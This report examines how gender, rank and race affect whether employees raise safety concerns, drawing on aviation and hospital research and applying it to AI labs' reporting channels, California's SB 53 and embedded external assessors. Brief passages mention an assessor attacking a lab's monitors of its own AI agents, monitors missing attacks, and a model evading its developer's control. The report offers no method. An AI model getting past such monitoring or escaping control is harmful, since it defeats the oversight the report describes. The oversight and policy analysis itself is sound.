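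More recent research has also found that a powerful position protects women less than it protects men. *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors* (Kundro and Rothbard, 2023) reports four studies of people who object to something at work on moral grounds, including an analysis of survey records from 33,715 people. Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton that the field surveys asked about retaliation for raising issues including health and safety, fraud and disagreement with management decisions.

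*Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* (Popovich, 2022) describes an experiment with 451 participants. They brainstormed ideas, and were allowed to look for inspiration online, then joined a group chat. One "teammate" in the chat was a program called Kevin or Kate, with either high or average power. The program refused to continue, saying that looking up ideas online could lead to plagiarism, which was "a serious moral issue and must be stopped".

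The researchers then classified the replies. Some participants thanked their teammate for making an important point, and others criticised or insulted them. One called Kate "a petulant little child". Few participants responded this way to powerful Kevin, but more did to powerful Kate, although the two sent identical messages.

### Why power protects men more

When a powerful woman objects, people's expectations about power conflict with their expectations about gender. *When Are Do-Gooders Treated Badly*, an earlier paper based on three experiments, argues that people expect those with legitimate power to raise moral objections and everyone else to go along with questionable practices. A vice-president who objects to a release therefore meets people's expectations, while a junior evaluator who raises the same objection seems to be overstepping.

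On that account alone, power should protect women and men equally. But people also expect women to be selfless, and Rothbard says that many see moral objectors as selfish because they disrupt the group to pursue their own principles. A powerful woman who objects therefore meets the expectations that come with her position but seems to violate those that come with her gender, a conflict that a powerful man doesn't face.

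Kundro and Rothbard found that observers saw female objectors as lower in self-control, for example as acting without thinking through the alternatives. Perceived warmth did not explain the difference in these studies, although earlier researchers often assumed that people punish outspoken women for seeming cold. So acting warmer would probably not help a woman who wants to stop a release.

In Wharton@Work's *Be Heard* (2023), Rothbard suggests that people assume a powerful man is worried about the organisation, but do not assume this about women or less powerful men. Women retaliated against powerful female objectors as much as men did, so a lab cannot count on preventing retaliation by having women report to other women.

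Race may affect how strong this reaction is. Social Science Space's *How Race Influences and Amplifies Backlash Against Outspoken Women* (2022) describes research by Brian Lowery and colleagues, who argue that people apply expectations about women most strongly to women of their own race. They ran experiments and studied attitudes to Hillary Clinton and to Anita Hill and Christine Blasey Ford, who each accused a US Supreme Court nominee of sexual misconduct.

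A white manager might therefore punish a white woman more than an Asian woman for breaking the rules of femininity, because the Asian woman may face other stereotypes instead. The effect on an employee would then depend partly on who the manager is, so an average for all women, or for all Asian women, would be misleading. In the federal survey, however, the gap in corrective action between women and men did not differ significantly between white and minority employees. The survey did not record managers' ethnicity, so it doesn't test Lowery's idea.

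Employees who have seen managers react this way may expect reprisals and want more certainty before raising a concern. Women may hesitate in this way whether they are junior or senior, while a promotion might make men considerably more willing to speak up.

### Framing a concern as good for the company

Kundro and Rothbard also tested a remedy, which they call an organisational frame. In this version, Kevin or Kate explained that plagiarism could hurt the platform and the people working on it, and that stopping the task would protect them. Retaliation fell for women and for men with average power, and Popovich reports that it no longer varied by gender or power. Powerful men had little need of the frame because they did not face more retaliation without it.

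The explanation fits the account of why objectors get into trouble. If people suspect an objector of being selfish, a clear statement of concern for the group removes the suspicion. Observers also rated people who used the frame as higher in self-control. An engineer at a lab might say that releasing a model without a certain test could cause an incident that harms users and the company, rather than that releasing it would be wrong.

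The experiment does not completely isolate this explanation, because the message with the organisational frame was also longer and gave more reasons, including the risk that participants might get into trouble. Some people may have responded better because the objection was more informative or because their own interests were at stake. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to avoid retaliation, but it matters to a lab deciding what to teach its staff. If the extra reasons led to the better response, employees should explain their concerns more fully, whether or not they mention loyalty to the company.

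Presenting a safety concern as a risk to the company suits some concerns better than others. An employee who fears that weak security will let someone steal a model can honestly say that the company would suffer. That is harder to say about a profitable product that harms people who are not customers. Describing that harm as a "reputational risk" may spare the employee a hostile reply, but executives may then decide that good publicity is enough to deal with it.

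Rothbard and Kundro do not want women to be responsible for preventing retaliation. They recommend that everyone, including powerful men, explain that their objections are meant to help the company. They also recommend that organisations train people to recognise their own bias and publicise objections that turned out to be useful. If only women and junior staff gave this explanation, managers might also come to see it as a sign of low status.

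## Evidence from hospitals and cockpits

Most research on employee voice comes from workplaces where silence rarely does more than financial harm. In an operating theatre or a cockpit, silence can kill, and staff have a professional duty to speak up. High stakes and a clear duty don't seem to be enough to remove the differences between groups, so a lab may not close most of its gaps by requiring everyone to report dangers. Rank still affects who speaks up, and crews ignore some warnings even in emergencies. Gender has a less consistent effect, and in some studies women are more willing to speak up than men.

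### Silence despite a duty to speak

For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they could have raised a concern. The crew members said they had stayed silent half the time, despite decades of industry training meant to prevent this. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressures.

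Captains were silent least often, and first officers (the co-pilots) and pursers (who lead the cabin crew) were silent most often. Flight attendants, who work under the pursers, fell in between, so silence doesn't simply increase as rank falls. Pursers carry the cabin's concerns to the cockpit, so they may more often have to speak to someone from another team who outranks them. Managers who have to take a team's concerns to a lab's executives are in a similar position.

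Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,490 crew members at a European airline for *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2014) and found that psychological safety partly explained the link between status and speaking up within teams. Whether pursers spoke up to the cockpit crew depended on how safe they felt within their own team, while how safe they felt with the cockpit crew made no detectable difference. If this holds at a lab, evaluators may find it easier to warn a product team when their own team backs them. The only woman or the only visa holder on a team may be less sure of that backing.

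Hospital researchers have studied circumstances more than demographic groups. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviews 26 studies of doctors and nurses. The factors it identifies include the risk to the patient, the clarity of the situation, the attitude of leaders, confidence gained from experience and the expectation that nothing will change. Neither gender nor ethnicity is on the list, but this may only mean that few of the studies tested them. The review also stops at the end of 2012.

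### Rank and gender in the same study

Gender is hard to separate from profession in hospitals. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* lists nurse samples that were 88% to 97% female and physician samples that were less than 20% female. If nurses in such samples spoke up more than physicians, the reason could be their gender, their training or the time they spend with patients. Studies that measure both rank and gender and account for profession are more informative.

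In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer asked airline pilots to read eight descriptions of a colleague's error and write down exactly what they would say to correct it. Among 157 male US pilots, captains used commands three times as often as first officers, who used hints three times as often as captains. With a storm ahead, a captain might order a turn of 30 degrees, while a first officer might remark that the radar return "looks mean". When the risk was higher, the share of direct requests from first officers rose from 24% to 47%, but hints remained their most common choice.

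Fischer then compared 28 female pilots with men who had similar experience, and concluded that "status rather than gender" shaped how they spoke. Captains of both genders were more forceful than first officers, but a sample of 28 women could easily miss a modest gender gap. Women, especially captains, more often gave a reason for a direct request. This may be an advantage, since pilots in another of Fischer's studies rated requests with a reason as more effective.

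Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, asked 474 staff at a Malaysian hospital how often they had spoken up in the previous four weeks. Among managers, 72% spoke up frequently, compared with 52% of other staff. Among women, 55% did, compared with 53% of men. After adjustment for profession, department, experience and other factors, the odds of speaking up frequently were 2.7 times as high for managers as for other staff, and 1.5 times as high for women as for men. The estimate for women was not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from 0.8 to 2.8, so the effect of gender could be as large as that of rank.

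Managers at this hospital also reported noticing more problems than other staff did, so part of the apparent effect of rank may come from noticing more problems (*h*) rather than from being more willing to speak (*s*). Men felt psychologically safer than women but did not speak up more often.

A study of Swiss cancer care avoids this problem by showing everyone the same errors. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 staff, mostly nurses, four scenarios in which a colleague makes a mistake, such as forgetting to disinfect their hands. The staff rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to speak up. Men's ratings were 0.41 points lower than women's after adjustment for other factors. If ratings followed a bell curve, this gap would mean that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 57% of the time.

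In the same analysis, having a managerial role made almost no difference to whether people were likely to speak up. But the analysis adjusted for how uncomfortable and difficult they found the decision. Staff without managerial roles found it more uncomfortable, which is one way low rank could keep them quiet, so the adjustment hides part of the effect of rank. Without the adjustment, managers had 1.7 times the odds of being likely to speak up, roughly the difference between 87% and 80%.

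Rank may matter more when the danger is uncertain. Toy, Daly Guris and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up*, asked 62 anaesthetists to imagine noticing that a patient was receiving inappropriate care. When they were asked to assume they were "pretty sure" of harm, neither rank nor gender significantly affected whether they would speak up. When they were asked to assume they were unsure, the odds of speaking up were about nine times as high for fully qualified anaesthetists as for final-year trainees, and gender still made no significant difference. In a scenario about a minor, repeated problem, men were significantly more likely than women to tell the surgeon that a patient's arm was slipping off its support.

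Only 11 of the 62 were fully qualified, so the true effect of rank could be much smaller. Toy and colleagues also adjusted for confidence and assertiveness, which rank and gender may influence.

| Study | Measure | Rank | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer | Directness in correcting an error | Captains much more direct | No clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Odds of speaking up frequently | 2.7 times as high for managers | 1.5 times as high for women, not significant |
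| Schwappach and Gehring | Stated likelihood of speaking up, from 1 to 7 | Almost no difference after adjustment | 0.41 points lower for men |
| Toy and colleagues | Odds of speaking up when harm is uncertain | About nine times as high for fully qualified staff | No significant difference |

Rank has a larger estimated effect than gender in three of the four studies, so it probably better predicts whether someone will speak up. If women speak up less only because they are more often junior, the gender gap may be small. For example, if 72% of managers and 52% of other staff at a lab spoke up frequently, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women were managers, then 56% of men and 54% of women would speak up frequently.

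### Challenging someone senior

The rank and gender of the person who makes the mistake also affect how willing staff are to speak up. In the Swiss scenario about a lumbar puncture, staff rated their willingness 0.33 points lower when a senior doctor broke a safety rule. They were least willing to speak up when a senior doctor forgot to disinfect their hands.

Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, varied the senior person's gender but not their rank. In a simulated emergency, 29 respiratory therapists each assisted a male or a female anaesthetist who deliberately made wrong decisions while the patient was running out of oxygen. The therapists challenged the woman more often and more effectively. The median score for a therapist's best challenge was 4 out of 6 with the female anaesthetist and 3 with the male.

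Less deference to senior women may be unfair to them, but in this experiment it would have made the patient safer. If the same thing happens at labs, employees may warn a female executive more readily than a male one, and leaders' gender would affect which concerns they hear. The experiment was small and used only one kind of emergency, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Trainees may not respond as readily to a leader's manner. In *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015), a senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions in a simulation while behaving in either a hierarchical or an inclusive way. The anaesthetist's manner made no significant difference to how likely trainees were to speak up. Bienefeld and Grote, by contrast, found that crew members who saw their leader as inclusive spoke up more within their teams. The findings may differ because people who speak up readily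 describe their leaders more favourably, or because a few minutes of friendliness are too little to undo years of deference.

### Warnings before a crash

Speaking up often fails to prevent an accident. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Crew members had raised a hazard in all but two.

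This finding and the survey in which crew members said they stayed silent half the time can both be true, because Noort and colleagues counted a crew as speaking up if anyone mentioned any hazard. If a crew has seven concerns and an even chance of voicing each one, independently of the others, it will stay silent about all seven less than 1% of the time. A first officer may mention the weather and still keep quiet about the captain's mistake. Fischer cites a US review that found failures to monitor or challenge errors in three-quarters of 37 major accidents.

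Noort and colleagues also recorded whether others rejected, ignored, acknowledged or acted on each warning. In 33 accidents, crews repeatedly responded poorly. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the airspeed was low, but the rest of the crew were busy looking for a strobe light and ignored the warnings.

In 82 accidents, the crew had acknowledged or acted on every warning. Some warnings came too late, and some problems were ones the crew could not fix. On one flight, the co-pilot remarked that there were a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react quickly enough and 24 people died. Noort and colleagues counted acknowledging a warning as good listening even if nobody acted on it. By that standard, an executive who replies politely to a warning has listened well. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) argues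 for assessing whether listeners engage with a concern, because this helps a team reach an accurate shared understanding of the danger.

Noort and colleagues report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains. This finding is uncertain because the reported test statistic is far too small to be significant as described.

The transcripts contain no evidence about gender, but some about national culture. Noort and colleagues used each airline's home country to estimate power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. When power distance was higher by half the scale, the odds that a junior crew member's remark would raise a hazard were about a third lower. Captains in high power-distance airlines did not listen noticeably worse, so junior crew members may have held back because of their own expectations or sense of what was proper.

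National reputations for hierarchy can be misleading. Fischer found that captains and first officers differed more in what they said they would say in the United States than in the three European countries. Earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had suggested that European cockpits were the more hierarchical ones.

All of the transcripts come from accidents. They exclude flights on which a warning prevented an accident, so they cannot show how often speaking up works.

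### Fixed phrases, checklists and crew training

In the early 1980s, airlines began training crews in teamwork, including how to monitor one another and intervene when they see a problem. This training is called crew resource management. Noort and colleagues found that in accidents after about 1981, crews listened better but a smaller share of their remarks raised concerns about hazards. They suggest that people who get an answer the first time have less need to repeat themselves. The training may also have prevented some accidents, in which case the data would mainly include those where it failed.

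The statistic for the overall improvement in listening has the same problem as the statistic for rank. Noort and colleagues have firmer evidence that the trend depended on culture and that listening improved over time in airlines from countries with low power distance. If training caused that improvement, it may have widened the gap between countries.

Hospitals teach similar techniques. Under the two-challenge rule, someone whose concern gets no adequate answer raises it again and then, if necessary, takes it to someone else. In advocacy-inquiry, the speaker describes what they see and why it worries them, then asks for the other person's view.

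Training staff to speak up has had mixed results. Okuyama and colleagues found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training, and three in which more staff felt able to speak. But *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised experiment in which a workshop did not produce the expected improvement.

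Staff may also avoid the direct phrases that such courses teach. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* reports on 13 simulations in which obstetricians made scripted errors. Team members with little authority mostly challenged them indirectly. In *Putting patients first*, a study of healthcare staff in Slovakia, some interviewees spoke up whatever the consequences, while others adapted their wording to the listener to avoid causing offence.

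The pilots in Fischer's study rated commands, the most direct wording, as less effective than statements of what the crew needed to do, even when the risk was high. An engineer at a lab who followed the pilots' advice might say "we need to fix the monitoring before this test, because we wouldn't notice if the model got out", rather than hinting that "monitoring looks a bit thin" or commanding "stop the test". That wording presents the problem as a shared one, as does the organisational frame that Kundro and Rothbard tested.

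There is little direct evidence on whether fixed phrases narrow the gap between women and men. In theory, they should do more for people who find speaking up awkward than for people who expect nobody to act. If a fixed phrase removed all the awkwardness (*e* = 0) for the engineers in the earlier table, the original engineer and the one who found speaking more awkward would both speak once they were 33% sure. The engineer who expects less action would still need to be 50% sure. A manager who gives a woman's word less weight may also still do so when she uses a fixed phrase.

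Checklists can further reduce the awkwardness of raising a concern by making the other person ask. If a release checklist requires a manager to ask each evaluator whether any test result is unresolved, an evaluator with a concern no longer has to interrupt anyone, and would have to give a false answer to keep quiet. But a checklist covers only the problems its writers thought of, and the person running it can still dismiss the answers.

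### How far the comparison with labs holds

AI labs resemble hospitals and airlines in several ways that affect whether staff speak up. Experts work in a hierarchy and under time pressure, which a release date can create just as a departure time can. Junior staff often watch the monitors or run the tests. As in medicine, the people with the most authority to stop a procedure are often those who decided to start it.

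Lab employees usually have more time than pilots to raise a concern. A first officer may have seconds to find the right words and only one person to tell, whereas an engineer can often spend days gathering evidence and choosing whom to approach. But a captain who believes a warning can act on it immediately, while a manager at a lab may have to persuade several executives. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. An engineer who says nothing about a flawed model is unlikely to be the first person it harms, and may lose more by delaying a valuable release than by staying silent.

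The biggest difference between these settings and AI labs is how people establish that a warning is right. A nurse who sees a wrong drug dose can compare it with an agreed standard, and the patient's reaction may settle any argument within hours. A forecast about a future model usually has no such standard, and hindsight may not settle it either. If the lab adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been mistaken, or the safeguards may have prevented the harm.

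Uncertainty of this kind could make group differences larger. Toy and colleagues found a clear effect of rank only when anaesthetists were unsure that a patient would come to harm. People worried about a future model are usually unsure in the same way. Stereotypes also last longer when feedback is slow. A captain who doubts a female first officer's warning about airspeed can check the instruments, but a manager may not find out for years whether a woman's forecast was right. The evidence from hospitals and cockpits is therefore a better guide to how labs treat reports of a skipped test or a missing log than to how they treat warnings about what a future model might do.

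## Reporting channels and working conditions at the labs

A manager who discounts what women or junior staff say does less harm if those employees can reach executives another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they accept anonymous reports, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to share some of these reports with their officers and directors. These channels suit concerns about catastrophes and broken rules better than concerns about biased outputs.

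The routes differ in who learns the employee's name and who can stop the concern:

| Route | Who learns the name | Who can stop the concern | Differences between groups it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager | The manager | None |
| Company chat | Everyone in the channel | Nobody, but readers can ignore it | Those that arise when managers don't pass concerns on |
| Message to a board member | The board member | The board member | The same |
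| Anonymous line at OpenAI | Nobody | The Compliance team | Fear of reprisals and bias against the speaker |
| Anonymous channel at Anthropic | Nobody | A designated executive | The same, but only for breaches of one policy |
| Anonymous process under California law | Nobody | Nobody, if the report qualifies | The same, but mainly for catastrophic risks |
| Outside assessor at the lab | The assessor and sometimes the lab | The assessor | Doubts about reports that nobody has checked |
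| Regulator | Often the regulator | The regulator | Bias within the company |

### Managers, meetings and company chat

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), last revised on 12 January, encourages staff to raise most safety concerns during normal work, such as in research discussions or launch meetings, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. This makes some sense, since an engineer who raises a flaw in a meeting can answer questions about it. But everyone in the meeting also knows who raised it, and a manager can end the matter by not passing it on. The policy tells managers to escalate concerns promptly but describes no check on whether they do.

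Under the policy, employees who disagree with a decision should also "pause and reflect" on whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is reasonable advice in a company where people argue about risk every day, but the employees most likely to follow it are probably those who already doubt themselves or who learned not to contradict superiors.

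An employee can also post a concern in a company chat channel, where an executive might see it without a manager's help. Readers can still judge the post by who wrote it, but colleagues can reply with evidence, and the written record makes it harder for someone else to take the credit. Staff who would rather discuss concerns privately have fewer options. OpenAI lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct.

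Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the company's safety commitments. The forum invites promotive voice (suggestions for improvement), and the anonymous channel invites prohibitive voice (warnings about problems). An employee who thinks the commitments themselves are too weak has a warning but no violation to report, so neither the forum nor the anonymous channel fits well.

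### OpenAI's Compliance team

OpenAI's employees can take a safety concern to the Compliance team at any time, or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI (2026) says the line has existed since April 2024 and is open around the clock. The company also says it cannot use metadata to identify anonymous users, and Compliance can exchange messages with them without learning who they are. When a report is anonymous, nobody can discount it because of the writer's gender or accent, and a visa holder has less to fear from making it.

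Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The stated goal is to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information, so Compliance can close a case without deciding whether their decision was right. Executives had already answered the two OpenAI employees who emailed them about poor monitoring, so Compliance could probably have closed their case.

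The policy has a more formal procedure for misconduct than for safety concerns:

| | Misconduct | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some kinds of case | Not mentioned |

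The categories of misconduct and safety concern overlap. An intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. An employee who alleges that a colleague skipped a required test on purpose may therefore get an investigation, while one who reports only that the test is missing gets a review without deadlines. Employees who are less sure of themselves will probably make the milder claim. If women are less confident than equally able men about security, as Coffman's experiments would suggest, their reports could go through the slower procedure more often.

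OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor appraisal after raising a concern may therefore find it hard to show that the appraisal was retaliation. Poor appraisals were among the most common forms of retaliation that Rehg and colleagues found at the US military base. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that recent firings at OpenAI show why self-policing is risky.

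### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about that officer's conduct go to the company's president.

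A report sent through this route goes directly to an executive. No manager has to find it credible or pass it on, so the last two steps in the formula for a concern's path to leadership, *c* and *u*, no longer depend on a manager's opinion of the employee. Much still depends on the one executive, who can reject the report.

The channel may be least useful for the concerns that women more often prioritize. A model that gives unfair answers to women or Hindi speakers is unlikely to breach a policy on catastrophic risks, so an employee who notices the problem has to raise it through the forum, a manager or another internal policy. OpenAI, by contrast, lists biased outputs as an example of a safety concern.

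Anthropic (2026) posted an updated version of the policy in March, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Asking a question requires less certainty than making an accusation, so the informal option could help people who doubt their own judgement. It will help those who fear reprisals less if employees have to give their names. Since April, the company has also had to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic's summary of that change does not mention whether the briefings cover employees' reports.

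Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and has not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff come under Google's code of conduct, which sets out reporting channels and forbids retaliation.

Google DeepMind gave a more favourable picture in its answers to a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey. It said its policies cover credible safety concerns even when nobody has broken a rule, and that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, employees may go to leadership or to outside authorities. OpenAI, which had published its policy, answered that it had no specific deadlines. It has since added deadlines, but only for reports of misconduct.

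All four companies that answered this part of the survey, including xAI, said that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers without management's approval. The survey answers are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't check those about internal documents. The survey still shows that whether a lab publishes its rules is separate from how good they are, although employees may be less likely to know about unpublished rules.

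OpenAI and Google DeepMind also told the Future of Life Institute that employees can report to a board member or board committee. OpenAI's 2026 policy doesn't list either among its suggested contacts, so an employee would have to know the option exists and be willing to write to someone far more senior. People who find it awkward to challenge a manager will probably find this even harder.

### California's SB 53

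California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains the clearest rule for raising a concern without going through a manager. It requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports and to update the person who made the report every month. Developers must also share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

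No manager decides whether the employee is credible enough for executives to hear the concern. But the law does not specify who should run the process, or whether directors must see the employee's own words or only a summary. The main text of OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly sharing, though OpenAI may cover them elsewhere.

A large frontier developer is one that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions on 26 January 2026. Other companies may have met them since.

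The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths from a loss of control over a model and harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define it. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon is clearly covered. LawAI says the term could be read broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide.

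This uncertainty could affect groups unequally. If women at a lab more often work in policy or operations, fewer of them may count as covered, even if they see the same documents as the safety team. Contractors are not covered, although LawAI notes that labs often rely on them to test models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors from coverage among the changes from an earlier bill.

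Covered employees can use the process to report breaches of the act's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The second category is narrow. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
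- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A hiring model that unfairly rejected thousands of women would not qualify, however much harm it did. OpenAI's directors might therefore receive every anonymous warning about a model escaping, but receive anonymous warnings about bias only if Compliance chose to escalate them.

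Even for concerns that qualify, the effect depends on how often people use the process. Suppose women and men each voice half of their concerns, managers credit 50% of what men say and 40% of what women say, and they pass up half of what they credit. Then 12.5% of men's concerns and 10% of women's reach leadership. If both groups take one concern in 20 to a process that always reaches directors, and the rest still go through managers, the figures rise to 16.9% and 14.5%, but the gap hardly changes. If women instead take 8% of their concerns there and men 5%, women's figure rises to 17.2%, slightly above men's. Women might use the process more if, as U4 found for corruption, they give particular weight to confidentiality when deciding whether to report.

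But people who report anonymously may still be identified. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote many internal reports, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. If only four people have seen a test result, a report about it has four possible authors. Members of small groups may be easier to identify. For example, colleagues may guess that the only Hindi speaker on a team wrote a report about a model's bad answers in Hindi.

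### Protection from retaliation

An employee whose identity is revealed has some legal protection. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to a manager or the authorities, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. LawAI points out a gap in this protection. The anonymous process requires only good faith, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can use it properly and still have no claim under this rule if the company identifies and punishes them.

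The burden of proof favours the employee. According to FindLaw's copy of the code, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees when a dismissal follows a poor appraisal and the manager's motives are unclear. The fine for violating California's whistleblower protections is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the smallest revenue a large developer can have, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more.

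Courts can also grant temporary relief before a case ends, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. Early relief matters most to dismissed visa holders, because they have little time to find another sponsor and a payment two years later would not help them stay in the country.

Protection also depends on where someone works. LawAI says that the California rules apply only to employees whose contracts fall under that state's law, which would normally exclude a Google DeepMind researcher in London. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI extends its protections to contractors and job applicants where EU law requires this, so a contractor in Dublin may have protection that one in San Francisco lacks. OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law compels it.

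Employees have some reason to be cautious about internal channels. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involve people who first reported internally. Three-quarters of the recipients of the commission's whistleblower awards also reported internally first. If the same share applies to all whistleblowers, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who report internally first as among those who go outside first. This is a crude estimate because the two figures describe different sets of people. Employers also can't easily retaliate over a report they don't know about.

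### Going to a regulator

OpenAI tells employees that they can always report to an outside authority without notifying the company first. Covered employees can call a hotline run by California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a suspected violation of the law. A regulator has no stake in the company's release dates and probably doesn't know the employee's manager.

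LawAI is less optimistic about what happens next, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the law doesn't require the outside channels to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The lack of guaranteed confidentiality could deter the people who worry most about exposure. Visa holders may also be wary of any government office. The workers in Grittner and Johnson's study complained less about unsafe workplaces when the risk of deportation rose. California's attorney general does not decide visas, but SB 53 also allows reports to "a federal authority", which is part of the government that does.

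### Assessors inside the labs

A newer route is to talk to an embedded assessor, an independent evaluator who works inside a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The assessor found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

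Both labs then promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Google and three other companies gave METR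 access to their most capable internal models.

Although the labs invited these assessors to examine models and safeguards, not to collect staff concerns, assessors who can run tests can also check what employees tell them. In the *Reject or Protect* experiments, outside confirmation closed the gap between women's and men's reports of abuse. If an engineer tells METR that a monitor misses certain attacks, and METR reproduces the problem, executives no longer have to rely on the engineer's word.

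Employees can raise concerns with assessors only if they can reach them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

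Pre-approval is a problem for the employees who most need another way to raise concerns. Someone who avoids their manager out of fear will not want the assessor to alert the company. The list may also leave out whole groups. If OpenAI chose 20 people at random, the list would have a two-in-three chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the staff. A list of senior people would include even fewer members of groups that are mostly junior.

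Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Charnock and colleagues recommend broader access to staff and a formal route for reporting serious findings, first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then, if they remain unresolved, to the board.

Assessors' public reports are a poor guide to what leadership hears through them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's executives can still see the redacted evidence.

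### What the staff survey may show

AIWI's survey of lab employees could show which of these channels they trust. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It has promised a report but does not appear to have published one yet. The listed topics do not include demographics, so the report may not compare groups. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, which protects respondents but will make it harder to compare labs.

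Koch told Transformer that an AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get labs to publish their whistleblowing policies.

Embedded assessors might be better placed to collect this information. Charnock and colleagues list questionnaires as one way assessors could gather evidence. An assessor could ask a representative sample of staff about concerns they never raised, then publish results by gender or visa status for groups large enough that individuals couldn't be identified.

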